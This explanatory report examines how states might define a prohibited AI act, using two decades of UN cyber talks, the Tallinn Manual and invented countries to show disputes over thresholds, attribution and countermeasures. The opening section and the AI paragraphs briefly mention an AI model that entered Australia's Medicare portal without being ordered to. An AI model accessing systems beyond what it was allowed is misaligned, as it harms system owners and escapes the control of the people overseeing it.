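# Defining a prohibited AI act when states cannot agree on thresholds

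## What does it take to define a prohibited act between states?

The best-known ban on acts between states is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Governments that want to ban other acts, such as a kind of cyber operation or a use of artificial intelligence, have to describe the act in words they all interpret the same way. They also have to agree on the level of harm, scale, autonomy or capability above which the ban applies. No police force enforces these bans and no court can hear every dispute about them, so the state that believes itself the victim is usually the first to judge whether another state has broken one.

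Cyber operations are the nearest precedent for AI, and UN members have argued about them for more than two decades. Six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), each made up of a small number of selected states, discussed cyber security between 2004 and 2021. They worked by consensus, which the 2016–2017 group failed to reach. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) opened the talks to every UN member, first in 2019–2021 and again in 2021–2025. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026. The Tallinn Manual, published in 2013 and expanded in 2017, is a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. It binds no state, though governments draw on it in their own legal positions.

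Participants in the UN talks agreed that international law applies to cyber operations, but they did not agree on where a hostile act begins. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty with events such as one in 2026, when a company's AI model entered Australia's Medicare portal without anyone having ordered it to.

### The parts of a prohibition

A full prohibition has six parts: an actor, a kind of conduct, a target, an effect, an intent and a degree. Drafters can leave some out, and each omission widens the ban.

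Two invented countries, Arvia and Belmora, have agreed that no state shall intentionally disable another state's hospitals by cyber means for more than 24 hours. Soldiers in Arvia's army break into the network of Belmora's hospitals and delete the appointment records, and the hospitals stay closed for two days. This meets every part of the rule, so Arvia has broken it.

If a criminal gang carried out the attack, the rule would not apply unless the gang was working for Arvia, because the rule applies only to states. If soldiers carried it out but only copied the records, they would not have caused the forbidden effect. The drafters could cover that case by changing the prohibited conduct to unauthorised entry itself, but this would also ban ordinary espionage, which many governments practise and would not want to give up. The target can also be unclear. If the soldiers attacked a private firm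 that runs the booking software and the hospitals closed as a result, whether Arvia had disabled "hospitals" would depend on whether the rule protects certain buildings and machines or the service that patients receive.

If the soldiers were aiming at an army depot and their code spread to the hospitals by itself, Arvia has a defence under the current rule because the rule requires intent. It would lose that defence if the drafters deleted "intentionally". The general law of state responsibility would not make intent necessary, because it requires neither intent nor damage unless the particular rule does. Degree also matters, so Arvia has not broken the rule if technicians restore the records after 23 hours.

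Some of these parts are much easier to prove than others. Belmora can count closed hospitals and lost hours without anyone's help, but the evidence of who gave the order, and why, is probably in Arvia. A ban based on effect and degree is therefore easier to police than one based on intent, but it applies only after the harm has happened.

Norm F, on critical infrastructure, shows how much drafters can leave open. It is one of 11 voluntary norms that a GGE drew up in 2015, and Kastelic (2026) reproduces it in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. It concerns a state carrying out or knowingly supporting cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public. This wording specifies a target, an effect and an intent, though "intentionally" may not govern "impairs".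 It specifies no degree of harm, so on its wording an hour's interruption counts as much as a month's. The norm also covers only activity contrary to a state's obligations under international law, and states dispute what that law requires. Kastelic recounts that delegations to the second OEWG also differed on which targets they singled out as critical, naming hospitals, elections, civil aviation and the technical core of the internet.

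### The ladder of legal categories

Existing law sorts hostile acts between states into categories of rising gravity, and the category determines what the victim may do in return.

The lowest level is a breach of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and the people and computers in it. Even this level is uncertain. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn that maintains an online guide to cyber law, records a debate over whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) reports that Brazil, France, Japan and Singapore were among the states in the second OEWG that called it a rule in its own right. Israel cautioned against using the group to settle the matter.

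Prohibited intervention also requires coercion. Chatham House (2019), the London policy institute, defines it as coercive behaviour that takes away a state's free will in its sovereign functions, in order to force an outcome in a matter reserved to that state. Australia gives the example of a cyber operation that manipulates another country's electoral system to change the result, which is reproduced in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*. Chatham House adds that intervention and breaches of sovereignty often overlap in practice.

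"Use of force" has a narrower meaning in the UN Charter than in everyday speech. CCDCOE's *Use of force* explains that the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, so it does not cover economic and political pressure. A cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of armed force, but Finland and Italy have both stated that there is no established definition of when an operation meets that test.

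*Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021) follows the International Court of Justice in treating armed attacks as the gravest forms of force. On this view, every armed attack by a state is a use of force, but many uses of force are not grave enough to be armed attacks.

The table takes the hospital example up the ladder. Governments could well argue over where some of these versions belong.

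| Category | A version of the hospital case | What Belmora may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | Arvia stops training Belmora's doctors | Retorsion: an unfriendly act that breaks no law, such as expelling diplomats |
| Breach of sovereignty | Arvia's soldiers delete hospital records | Countermeasures, if sovereignty is a rule; if not, retorsion, unless the deletion breaks some other rule |
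| Prohibited intervention | The soldiers lock the records until Belmora leaves an alliance | Countermeasures |
| Use of force | The soldiers tamper with drug pumps and injure several patients | Countermeasures, which may not involve force |
| Armed attack | The soldiers shut down life support across the country and kill hundreds | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Belmora might suspend a trade treaty with Arvia, or break into the server running the operation and disable it. Either response is lawful if Arvia's deletion of the records counts as breaking a rule. Otherwise, Belmora is breaking the law, and Arvia may be entitled to take countermeasures against it.

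Governments can disagree about the legal consequences of calling an act "force". On the view that Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg attribute to the United States, any unlawful use of force can give the victim a right to use force in self-defence. They reject that view and hold that a state can suffer force without being allowed to respond with force. Two delegates who disagree on this point could accept the same definition of force and still disagree about whether an act that meets it permits a missile strike in response.

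Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg let the injured state decide whether an event was a use of force, based on a "reasonable but necessarily subjective appreciation" of what happened. A vague threshold therefore gives more freedom to the responding state as well as the attacker.

### Attribution, countermeasures and due diligence

Before Belmora can respond against Arvia, it has to attribute the act, which means establishing who carried it out and whether it legally counts as the act of a state. Investigators trace the operation to machines and then to people, and lawyers ask what connects those people to a government. An act legally counts as a state's if the state's own organs carried it out, or if others did so under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. It does not become Arvia's act merely because the person responsible is an Arvian national, or because the company responsible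 is registered or has its headquarters in Arvia.

States disagree about how much evidence an accuser must provide. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that in the OEWG, Iran and Russia argued against attributing responsibility to a state without technical evidence. Australia, Denmark and France replied that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence. Both positions have some merit, since publishing evidence can expose intelligence sources, but withholding it leaves other states unable to check an accusation.

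The conditions for countermeasures limit the damage that a wrong accusation can do. Belmora may act only to make Arvia stop or repair the harm, never to punish it, and its measures must be proportionate. According to the national positions in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, Belmora should also call on Arvia to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic would relax some of these steps when they are impractical or the matter is urgent. If Belmora has misjudged the facts, it is responsible for its own unlawful conduct. Even so, Brazil doubts that customary law settles when countermeasures are lawful. It points out that attackers can disguise themselves, and that some states are far better able than others to trace an attack or check a claim. Governments also disagree about who may join in. Estonia would let uninjured states take countermeasures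 in support of a victim, while Canada sees too little state practice to conclude that the law allows it.

Due diligence is a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. It matters when the harmful act cannot be attributed to that state. Suppose the gang runs its attack from a data centre in Arvia, and Arvia's government knows and does nothing. Only the failure to stop the attack is attributable to Arvia. If the duty is binding, that failure is unlawful, and Belmora may take countermeasures against Arvia. If it is not, Belmora can protest and resort to retorsion.

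States disagree on whether due diligence is a binding obligation. France and Japan described it as one in the OEWG, as Gronke and Steinbrecher note, and Thailand and Egypt tied it to what a state is capable of doing. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have placed it among the voluntary norms, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*. Even a binding duty would be too vague to apply, because states have not yet agreed how much a government must know and what it must then do.

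### Rules, norms and confidence-building measures

A binding rule comes from a treaty or from customary law, and a state that breaks it incurs legal responsibility. A voluntary norm describes how states expect one another to behave. Breaking a norm brings criticism and perhaps retorsion, but other states may take countermeasures only if the act also breaks a binding rule. The UN talks did not always distinguish the two. Kastelic attributes part of the confusion to the agenda of the 2014–2015 GGE, which gave international law its own item but kept the word "rules" in the title of the older item on norms. Some governments think the norms' main defect is that they are voluntary. Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia argued that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace, while Canada, Germany and the United States replied that the problem is poor compliance with what states have already accepted.

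A confidence-building measure need not forbid anything. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, describes these measures as steps that states agree on to reduce misunderstanding and tension. The main cyber example is a worldwide directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident. By its launch on 9 May 2024, 92 states had nominated a contact. A few weeks later, the UN secretariat tested it by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. An official can call a counterpart about a failing hospital network without first deciding whether anyone broke the law. Some states objected to any use of the directory to make political judgements about other states' conduct.

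### Three uses of a threshold

Negotiators use thresholds for three purposes, and a threshold that suits one may suit another badly. A threshold can make an act unlawful, as the 24-hour threshold does in the rule between Arvia and Belmora. It can permit a response, as the line between force and armed attack does for self-defence. Or it can be a notification trigger, which requires one party to inform another of an event whether or not anyone did wrong.

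Each purpose requires different facts. To decide that Arvia acted unlawfully, Belmora must establish who acted and that the act was a breach. To respond with force, the breach must also be grave enough, and Belmora must be confident enough about who was responsible to risk a war. A report can rest on the event alone, such as hospitals losing power at nine o'clock for reasons not yet known. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a needless report wastes some officials' time while a needless counterattack can kill people.

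The law on self-defence already contains two of these thresholds. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, an armed attack permits the victim to use force, and using that force obliges the victim to report its measures to the Security Council. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* gives the reporting duty its own rule. The response triggers the duty, so a state that is attacked and does nothing owes no report under Article 51.

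Drafters can set a notification trigger far below the level at which an act becomes unlawful. Arvia and Belmora could agree to report any hospital outage longer than two hours while still disagreeing about how many deaths make an armed attack. But a government that reports an outage also reveals a weakness. In the OEWG, states insisted that confidence-building measures remain voluntary and respect national sovereignty, and Dominioni records that proposals to add real-time information sharing to the contact directory met with concern.

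## What did two decades of UN cyber talks agree, and where did they stop?

The contact directory is one of the few working tools to come out of UN talks on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's name for roughly what others call cyber. The General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998 and later set up six groups of governmental experts (GGEs) and two open-ended working groups (OEWGs). According to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), both OEWGs and four of the GGEs agreed on a substantive report. The GGEs of 2004–2005 and 2016–2017 did not.

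None of those six reports defines a hostile cyber act. The drafters instead used phrases that governments with opposite views could all accept.

### 2010 to 2015: the law applies

The 2010 report mostly recommended more talks. It called for confidence-building measures, further dialogue on norms, and a search for common terms and definitions. That search was still going on 15 years later, when states used the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) to encourage one another to keep sharing their national views on technical terms. Russia, Syria and Iran had asked the working group for an agreed glossary.

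In 2013 a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed for the first time that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. The experts also named some of that law, including sovereignty, human rights and the rules on state responsibility. Governments could accept all this while disagreeing about what a cyber attack was, because the experts had not settled how the law applies. Every later round took up that question.

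The 2015 report went further. Its list of principles, which Gronke and Steinbrecher reproduce, includes non-intervention and the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. The experts restated the ban in the Charter's terms but gave no example of a cyber operation that would break it.

The experts worded self-defence even more carefully. Article 51 of the Charter preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence". The experts kept the "inherent right" but made it a right to take "measures consistent with international law and as recognized in the Charter". Governments that believe in armed self-defence against cyber attacks can read the phrase as including it, because the Charter recognises such a right in Article 51, while governments that reject the idea can read "measures" as a complaint to the Security Council. The experts also recalled that the Charter applies "in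 its entirety", which includes Article 51 without naming it.

The experts treated the law of war in a similar way, listing its principles without naming the body of law. The report refers to "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction", to be followed "where applicable". These principles belong to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction, for instance, requires armed forces to direct their attacks at military targets and not at civilians.

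The same report contains the 11 voluntary norms, lettered (a) to (k). The table summarizes each norm and lists a question its wording leaves open.

| Norm | What a state should do | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make ICTs more secure and prevent harmful practices | Which practices are harmful |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution | How much information justifies an accusation |
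| (c) | Not knowingly let its territory be used for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs | What a government must know, and which acts are wrongful |
| (d) | Cooperate against criminal and terrorist use of ICTs | Which uses are terrorist |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy | How far security may limit them |
| (f) | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations | How much harm is needed |
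| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure | What protection is adequate |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | When a request is appropriate |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and stop the spread of malicious tools | Which tools are malicious |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities | To whom, and how soon |
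| (k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own for attacks | What counts as harm |

Only norms (c), (f) and (k) resemble prohibitions, because they describe conduct that governments should avoid. But the experts said from the start that the norms do not forbid anything that international law otherwise allows, and states reaffirmed this in the 2025 report. An accusation under any of the three therefore still depends on legal thresholds that the norms do not address.

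### June 2017: the disputed paragraph

The fifth GGE had 25 members, and its mandate included how international law applies. It held four week-long sessions under Karsten Geier, a German diplomat, and ended on 23 June 2017 without a report.

The dispute centred on paragraph 34 of the draft, which concerned lawful responses to a cyber operation. The UN did not publish the draft, so outsiders know about the paragraph only from those who argued about it.

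In his closing statement, Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, cited the paragraph by number and said it would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise sanctions, and even military action, by states claiming to be victims. He objected to equating the malicious use of ICTs with an "armed attack" under Article 51. He also rejected the references to humanitarian law because he said they would legitimise war by these means. The Cuban Ministry of Communications has since repeated the core of this position, saying it is unacceptable to reinterpret the Charter, in the context of ICTs, in ways that could legitimise aggression and military action.

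The American expert, Markoff, thought the same draft was too weak. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she said she had sought "clear and direct statements" on self-defence, humanitarian law and state responsibility, including countermeasures. Some participants had told her it was premature to decide whether these bodies of law apply. She concluded that they believed their states were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions". Others had argued that a report on the peaceful settlement of disputes should not discuss force. Markoff called this a false dichotomy, because rules on lawful responses also restrain the state that responds.

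Markoff complained that the draft took no clear position on whether these bodies of law apply. Neither expert argued for a particular threshold. Even if the group had agreed that the law applies, governments would still not have known how much damage a cyber operation must cause to count as an armed attack.

Geier gave his own account four months later to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, in the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017). Without blaming any state by name, he said "deep divisions" had remained on some aspects of how international law applies and on what should follow from the group's work. After the last session he spent weeks looking for a compromise and suggested an extra informal meeting. The "overwhelming majority" of experts, but not all, could accept his terms.

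Geier also wrote that, before the talks failed, the experts had proposed templates for assessing how severe an incident was, procedures for one state to notify another officially of a malicious incident, and standard forms for requesting information about serious incidents. The severity templates and notification procedures would have given governments a practical threshold they could use without any ruling on self-defence. The group could adopt its report only as a whole, so it lost these proposals along with paragraph 34.

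### Two tracks and two reports

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups in place of one. Resolution 73/27 created the first OEWG, and resolution 73/266 created a sixth GGE. According to UNIDIR's *Existing and potential threats* (2026), the split resulted from the 2017 failure. Cuba has said that Russia and a group of like-minded countries, including Cuba, proposed the OEWG.

The OEWG finished first, in March 2021. Its report carried weight because all UN members had agreed to it, but it contained less on international law than the GGE's. States reaffirmed that international law applies and recommended further study of how it applies. The chair put much of the disagreement into a separate summary, issued in his own name and marked as not representing a consensus. In it, he noted that some questions about how international law applies had yet to be fully clarified.

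In their report a few months later, the GGE's experts repeated the 2015 phrase about "measures" and so again did not name the right of self-defence. They named humanitarian law for the first time in the series, noting that it "applies only in situations of armed conflict". They called for further study of "how and when" its principles apply to ICTs, and said that recalling them "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The word "when" leaves open whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict by itself or the law applies only once a conventional war is under way.

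The GGE also published an official compendium in which participating governments set out their views of the law. This put more specific interpretations on the UN record, but each one committed only the government that wrote it.

### The final report of 2025, draft by draft

The second OEWG heard 3,210 statements over 11 sessions. Gronke and Steinbrecher count 44 states taking part in the discussion of international law at the first session and 73 at the last. States adopted three annual progress reports, and then a final report on 11 July 2025.

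The chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, put forward successive drafts of the final report. The first, known as the zero draft, contained a sentence on the use of force. Under it, a cyber operation could qualify if it matched the "scale and effects" of a conventional operation that does. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* quotes this test in its comparison of the drafts.

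Gafoor removed the sentence in his first revision, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*. Digital Watch lists the EU, Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the sentence's supporters, and Russia, Cuba and Iran among those who wanted it removed. At the last session, Brazil joined the Netherlands, Finland and the United Kingdom in asking for language on the threshold, while Israel and Russia both resisted it, so the division was not simply between Western states and their rivals. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), El Salvador regretted the loss of what it called an important reference.

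The deleted sentence would have settled less than its supporters hoped. It compares a cyber operation with a conventional one that already counts as force, so it helps most when the cyber operation causes the kind of damage that bombs cause. Suppose Arvia's soldiers erase Belmora's tax records and nobody is hurt. No obvious conventional operation has the same effects, so two governments could both accept the sentence and still disagree about whether the erasure counts as force.

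In the adopted text, states simply quote Article 2(4) of the Charter, which bans the use of force. They add that conduct outside this ban may still, "depending on the circumstances", breach other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention. So they agreed that a cyber operation can be unlawful without being a use of force, but did not say in which circumstances. They also quote the Charter's articles on settling disputes peacefully, but not Article 51, on self-defence. During the talks, Austria and South Africa had stressed a state's right to defend itself against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack. Cuba, Russia and Syria replied that states had not agreed that a malicious use of ICTs could be an armed attack.

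Other passages changed as well.

| Subject | In one or more drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal topics for deeper study | Territorial sovereignty, due diligence, the duties of non-state actors, and the protection of infrastructure and data | An older and more general list, which includes sovereignty and due diligence |
| Humanitarian law | References to a Red Cross conference resolution and to states' working papers | A quotation from the 2021 GGE report, and a note that states "expressed views" |
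| Peaceful use | ICTs for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | ICTs for peaceful purposes, and use consistent with international law |
| Critical infrastructure | Named sectors, such as health, energy and water | No list of sectors |
| Commercial hacking tools | Safeguards and oversight of the market | A call for "meaningful action", and for use consistent with international law |
| Future talks on law | A separate thematic group | No separate group |

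Some proposals never reached the adopted text. For example, the United States raised concern about adversaries planting malicious software in critical infrastructure for later use, but states did not agree to mention it. Planting such software would be a natural candidate for a prohibited act, since the intruder has entered the system but has not yet damaged anything.

In paragraph 39 of the adopted report, states reaffirm that international law, in particular the Charter, is "applicable and essential to maintaining peace, security and stability". Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, mistakenly wrote that the chair had removed the earlier language reaffirming that international law applies. The reaffirmation, which has been central to the talks since 2013, is weaker than it looks, because Russia and Australia both accepted it while still disagreeing about how much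 of the law applies. In its statement on the adoption, Russia called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to ICTs unacceptable. Australia regretted that the report did not record all the progress states had made on the law.

### Does humanitarian law apply?

Some of the most detailed legal discussion in the second OEWG was about humanitarian law, but the group's reports contain very little on it. Most states held that humanitarian law covers the use of ICTs in armed conflict. Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia and China had reservations, arguing that recognising that it applies could legitimise the military use of ICTs and turn cyberspace into a battlefield.

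Estonia, France, Italy and Switzerland were among those who replied that humanitarian law exists to limit harm to civilians, and that applying it does not make a war lawful. The Red Cross made the same argument. Support also came from outside Europe. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Senegal and South Korea helped write a working paper on how to protect civilians from cyber operations and which operations are forbidden during armed conflict. Speaking for the Arab Group, Tunisia said that the Middle East had already seen direct violations of humanitarian law through ICTs.

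In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from ICT activities during armed conflict. Its supporters called it a consensus document and wanted the OEWG to build on it. Russia did not regard the work on protecting civilians as consensus-based, and the OEWG's final report does not mention the resolution.

States only repeated the 2021 sentence in which the GGE called for further study, and noted that they had "expressed views, without prejudice to their positions" on humanitarian law. Switzerland welcomed this as a basis for further talks, while El Salvador called the lack of anything more meaningful a missed opportunity. In another paragraph, states acknowledged that ICTs have already been used in conflicts and that this affects "civilians and civilian objects", though they could not agree on which law forbids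 the harm.

### Infrastructure, contacts and artificial intelligence

States found it easier to agree on what to protect than on which attacks are unlawful. In the 2025 report, they reaffirmed the norms on critical infrastructure and warned that damage to it can have "cascading domestic, regional and global effects". They also expressed concern about attacks on undersea cables, satellite communications, humanitarian organisations and the systems that control industrial machinery.

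However, the report lets each state decide which infrastructure it designates as critical, so the target of the norm remains open. The previous year's progress report had named the health, maritime, aviation, finance, energy and water sectors, and El Salvador objected to the list's removal. Russia had opposed naming sectors because doing so might imply that one list suits every country. Ghana and Fiji also insisted on each state's right to decide. If Belmora designates its tax office as critical and Arvia does not regard tax offices as critical anywhere, both can accept norm (f) and still disagree about whether it protects the records.

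Confidence-building produced the most practical results. States agreed on eight voluntary measures:

- nominating contacts for the directory and using it;
- holding regular dialogue between governments;
- sharing national strategies, laws and policies;
- developing and practising confidence-building measures together;
- exchanging information on partnerships that strengthen ICT security;
- organising seminars and training;
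- exchanging good practice on protecting critical infrastructure;
- working with the private sector.

The UN secretariat now tests the directory every six months, and states held a simulation exercise in March 2025. The secretariat also drafted a template for messages between contacts, and Thailand suggested adding fields for urgency and confidentiality. The zero draft would have had states adopt the template, but the final report only recommends discussing it further. States also proposed to study how confidence-building measures could help in "severe ICT incidents" affecting critical infrastructure, but they did not define "severe". The 2017 group had worked on severity templates and notification procedures, but eight years later states had still not agreed on what kind of event should prompt them to use the directory.

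The 2025 report deals with artificial intelligence in two short paragraphs. States noted that AI can create both vulnerabilities and security solutions, and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They called for AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure. The second paragraph links AI and other technologies to the growing importance of data protection.

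These paragraphs treat AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, and as something that needs protection. They do not cover an AI system that breaks into a network without being told to, and they do not define a prohibited act or create a duty to report.

Governments disagreed even about this. Indonesia, Singapore and the African Group were among those wanting more attention to the security risks of new technologies. The United States and Israel warned against too much emphasis on risk, and the EU did not want to duplicate work on AI in other forums. Russia objected to splitting the agenda into supposedly independent topics, including AI. Cuba disputed the opening statement that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". After the adoption, it put on record that states had no common understanding on the point.

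### The Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism took over these questions and has no end date. It is designed to hold a substantive plenary session each year and a review conference every five years. Between plenaries, one thematic group deals with specific security challenges and another with helping states build cyber capacity.

The chair's zero draft had included a thematic group on international law. Switzerland, Mexico, Thailand and many African and Latin American states supported it. Zimbabwe hoped it would help to write a comprehensive legal instrument. The United States opposed the group because some states had said they would use it to pursue new binding obligations. The EU, Australia and Estonia argued that international law should be part of all the discussions rather than have a separate group. China objected that such a group would upset the balance between norms and international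 law. Gafoor dropped the group in his second revision.

Some of the states that wanted the report to include a test for force opposed the group in which governments could have kept discussing one. Egypt called the omission "very alarming" and asked for a round table on international law instead. The Arab Group said it would seek to change the arrangement at the review conference.

Governments also entered the new forum disagreeing about its purpose. Russia expects it to develop binding rules and wants a universal convention on information security. Israel holds that no new binding instrument is needed and that states should first reach a common understanding of existing law. The final report accommodates both by mentioning the possibility of additional binding obligations, "if appropriate". The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any one government can keep a threshold out of its texts. Iran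 and Israel both insisted on this rule when they accepted the report.

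## Where did the Tallinn Manual experts and governments draw the line?

The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, included the threshold that governments later kept out of the UN's 2025 report. The Manual required agreement only among the lawyers who wrote it.

The Tallinn Manual project grew out of a wave of hostile cyber operations against Estonia in 2007, most of them from Russian territory. Estonia had joined NATO three years earlier, and NATO's members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so their legal advisers had to decide whether the operations were an armed attack. The advisers "had no ready answers", write Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, a survey of how governments interpret the law on when states may use force. In 2009 the CCDCOE invited a group of independent experts to Tallinn to work on the question.

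### Who wrote the Manual

Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, directed both editions of the Tallinn Manual. The first group of experts held eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012 and covered the use of force and armed conflict. A later group wrote the peacetime rules, including those on sovereignty, for the 2017 edition, which CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page credits to 19 authors. All of them served in a personal capacity. In the introduction to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, Schmitt stresses that the text does not represent the views of NATO, the centre or any government. The experts meant to restate the law as it stood in June 2016, without proposing improvements.

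Both editions of the Tallinn Manual consist of numbered rules, each followed by a commentary. Every expert had to accept a rule before it was included. Observers, including the Red Cross, joined the discussions but could not block a rule. Where the experts agreed on a principle but not on its details, they wrote the principle as the rule and recorded their disagreement in the commentary.

The commentary uses set phrases to show how much support each view had in these disputes. Jensen, who was a member of both groups of experts, explains them in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. "Some of the experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. If the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it, but they knew that others did. A government lawyer who cites a rule is therefore relying on wording the whole group accepted, while one who cites the commentary may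 be relying on the view of only two people.

The UN talks and the Tallinn Manual experts both worked by consensus, but the experts printed their disagreements next to the rules, so readers can see how far they agreed.

### Scale and effects

The experts took their main test from the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States was supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The judges distinguished an armed attack from lesser violence, such as a minor border clash, by its scale and effects. They also held that arming and training the rebels was a use of force by the United States, but that merely funding them was not.

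The court had applied the scale and effects test only to armed attacks. The experts extended it to uses of force. They reasoned that every armed attack is also a use of force, so the same test could identify both, with a higher threshold for armed attacks. Their Rule 69 compares cyber operations with non-cyber force, as did the sentence later deleted from the UN's zero draft. They also concluded from the court's ruling on arms and training that an act can be a use of force without directly injuring anyone or damaging anything.

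The test is clear when a cyber operation has violent results. Israel (2020) gives the example of hacking a railway to make trains collide, and Poland (2022) gives the examples of an air accident and a collision between ships. New Zealand (2020) would treat disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling system as an armed attack if it caused serious damage and loss of life. In 2012, Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, compared such operations to dropping a bomb or firing a missile.

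Rule 69 refers to "scale and effects" but specifies no number of deaths or sum of money. Finland (2020) thinks it impossible to set a precise quantity. Governments also disagree about what each term covers. For the Manual's experts, "scale" covers the quantitative side and "effects" the qualitative side. The African Union's members count an attack's duration, targets and weapons as scale, and the extent of the damage as effects. Australia defines scale as how serious or extensive the damage is. A treaty that used "scale and effects" without defining the terms would have the same ambiguity.

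### The eight factors

Schmitt had already proposed six factors for judging operations that cause no physical damage in a 1999 article: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability and presumptive legitimacy. The Manual's experts adopted them and added others, including military character and state involvement. These eight also appear in a 2022 publication of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, which Schmitt quotes in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. The experts offered the factors as a prediction of what governments would consider. The Netherlands endorsed them in 2021 but noted that they are not binding legal criteria.

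Suppose Arvia's military intelligence service breaks into Belmora's stock exchange and scrambles the records that match buyers with sellers. Trading stops for four days, until engineers rebuild the records from backups. Nobody is hurt and no machine is damaged.

| Factor | What it measures | Belmora's stock exchange | Does it suggest force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad, widespread and lasting the harm is | Investors cannot sell and companies cannot raise money for four days, but there is no injury or damage | Unclear |
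| Immediacy | How soon the effects appear, and so how little time diplomats have | Trading stops within minutes | Yes |
| Directness | How short the chain of causes is | The halt follows directly, but any later bankruptcies also depend on lenders and investors | Yes, for the halt |
| Invasiveness | How far the operation intrudes into protected systems | Arvia's officers reach the core of a closely guarded network | Yes |
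| Measurability | How well the victim can identify and count the effects | Belmora can count lost trading hours, but not lost confidence | Partly |
| Military character | How closely the operation is tied to military activity | A military service runs it, but no troops move | Weakly |
| State involvement | How closely a state is behind it | Arvia's own officers carry it out | Yes |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law normally permits this kind of act | Economic pressure is normally lawful, but Arvia did more than refuse to trade | Disputed |

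Schmitt and Pakkam explain that only severity can settle a case by itself and that the weight of the other factors varies with the circumstances, so Belmora cannot simply add up the last column. They think other states would be unlikely to treat a deeply invasive operation as force if it caused only inconvenience, but might if it crippled a national economy. Four days without a stock exchange falls somewhere between the two. If trading had resumed after an hour, few governments would speak of force, even though Arvia's operation would have been just as invasive and just as military. If the exchange had stayed shut for two months and pension funds had stopped paying, Belmora would have a much better case.

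Some of the factors are odd guides to whether an act is a use of force. A state breaks the ban on force only if the act is attributable to it, so the state involvement factor partly repeats a condition that Belmora has to meet anyway. Measurability gives more weight to harm that is easy to count, but a lasting loss of trust in the exchange could hurt Belmora more than the missed trades.

Governments also choose their own factors for assessing an operation's scale and effects. Germany (2021) includes how well organised and coordinated the operation was. The United States (2021) adds the attacker's intent. NATO's cyber doctrine of 2020 includes whether the effects are reversible, which would help Arvia because the engineers recovered the records. Schmitt and Pakkam concede that there is "no consensus recipe" for this assessment.

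### Where the experts disagreed

The closest real test case was Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It had changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant until many of them broke. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The Manual's experts regarded such physical destruction as a use of force, but in the 2013 commentary only "some" of them thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack. The damage was clear, so they were disagreeing about whether it was severe enough.

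State practice has not settled where the line falls. Brazil observed in 2021 that no government was generally understood to have ever claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on the use of force. That includes Iran, although its armed forces declared in 2020 that cyber operations causing grave and widespread material damage are uses of force.

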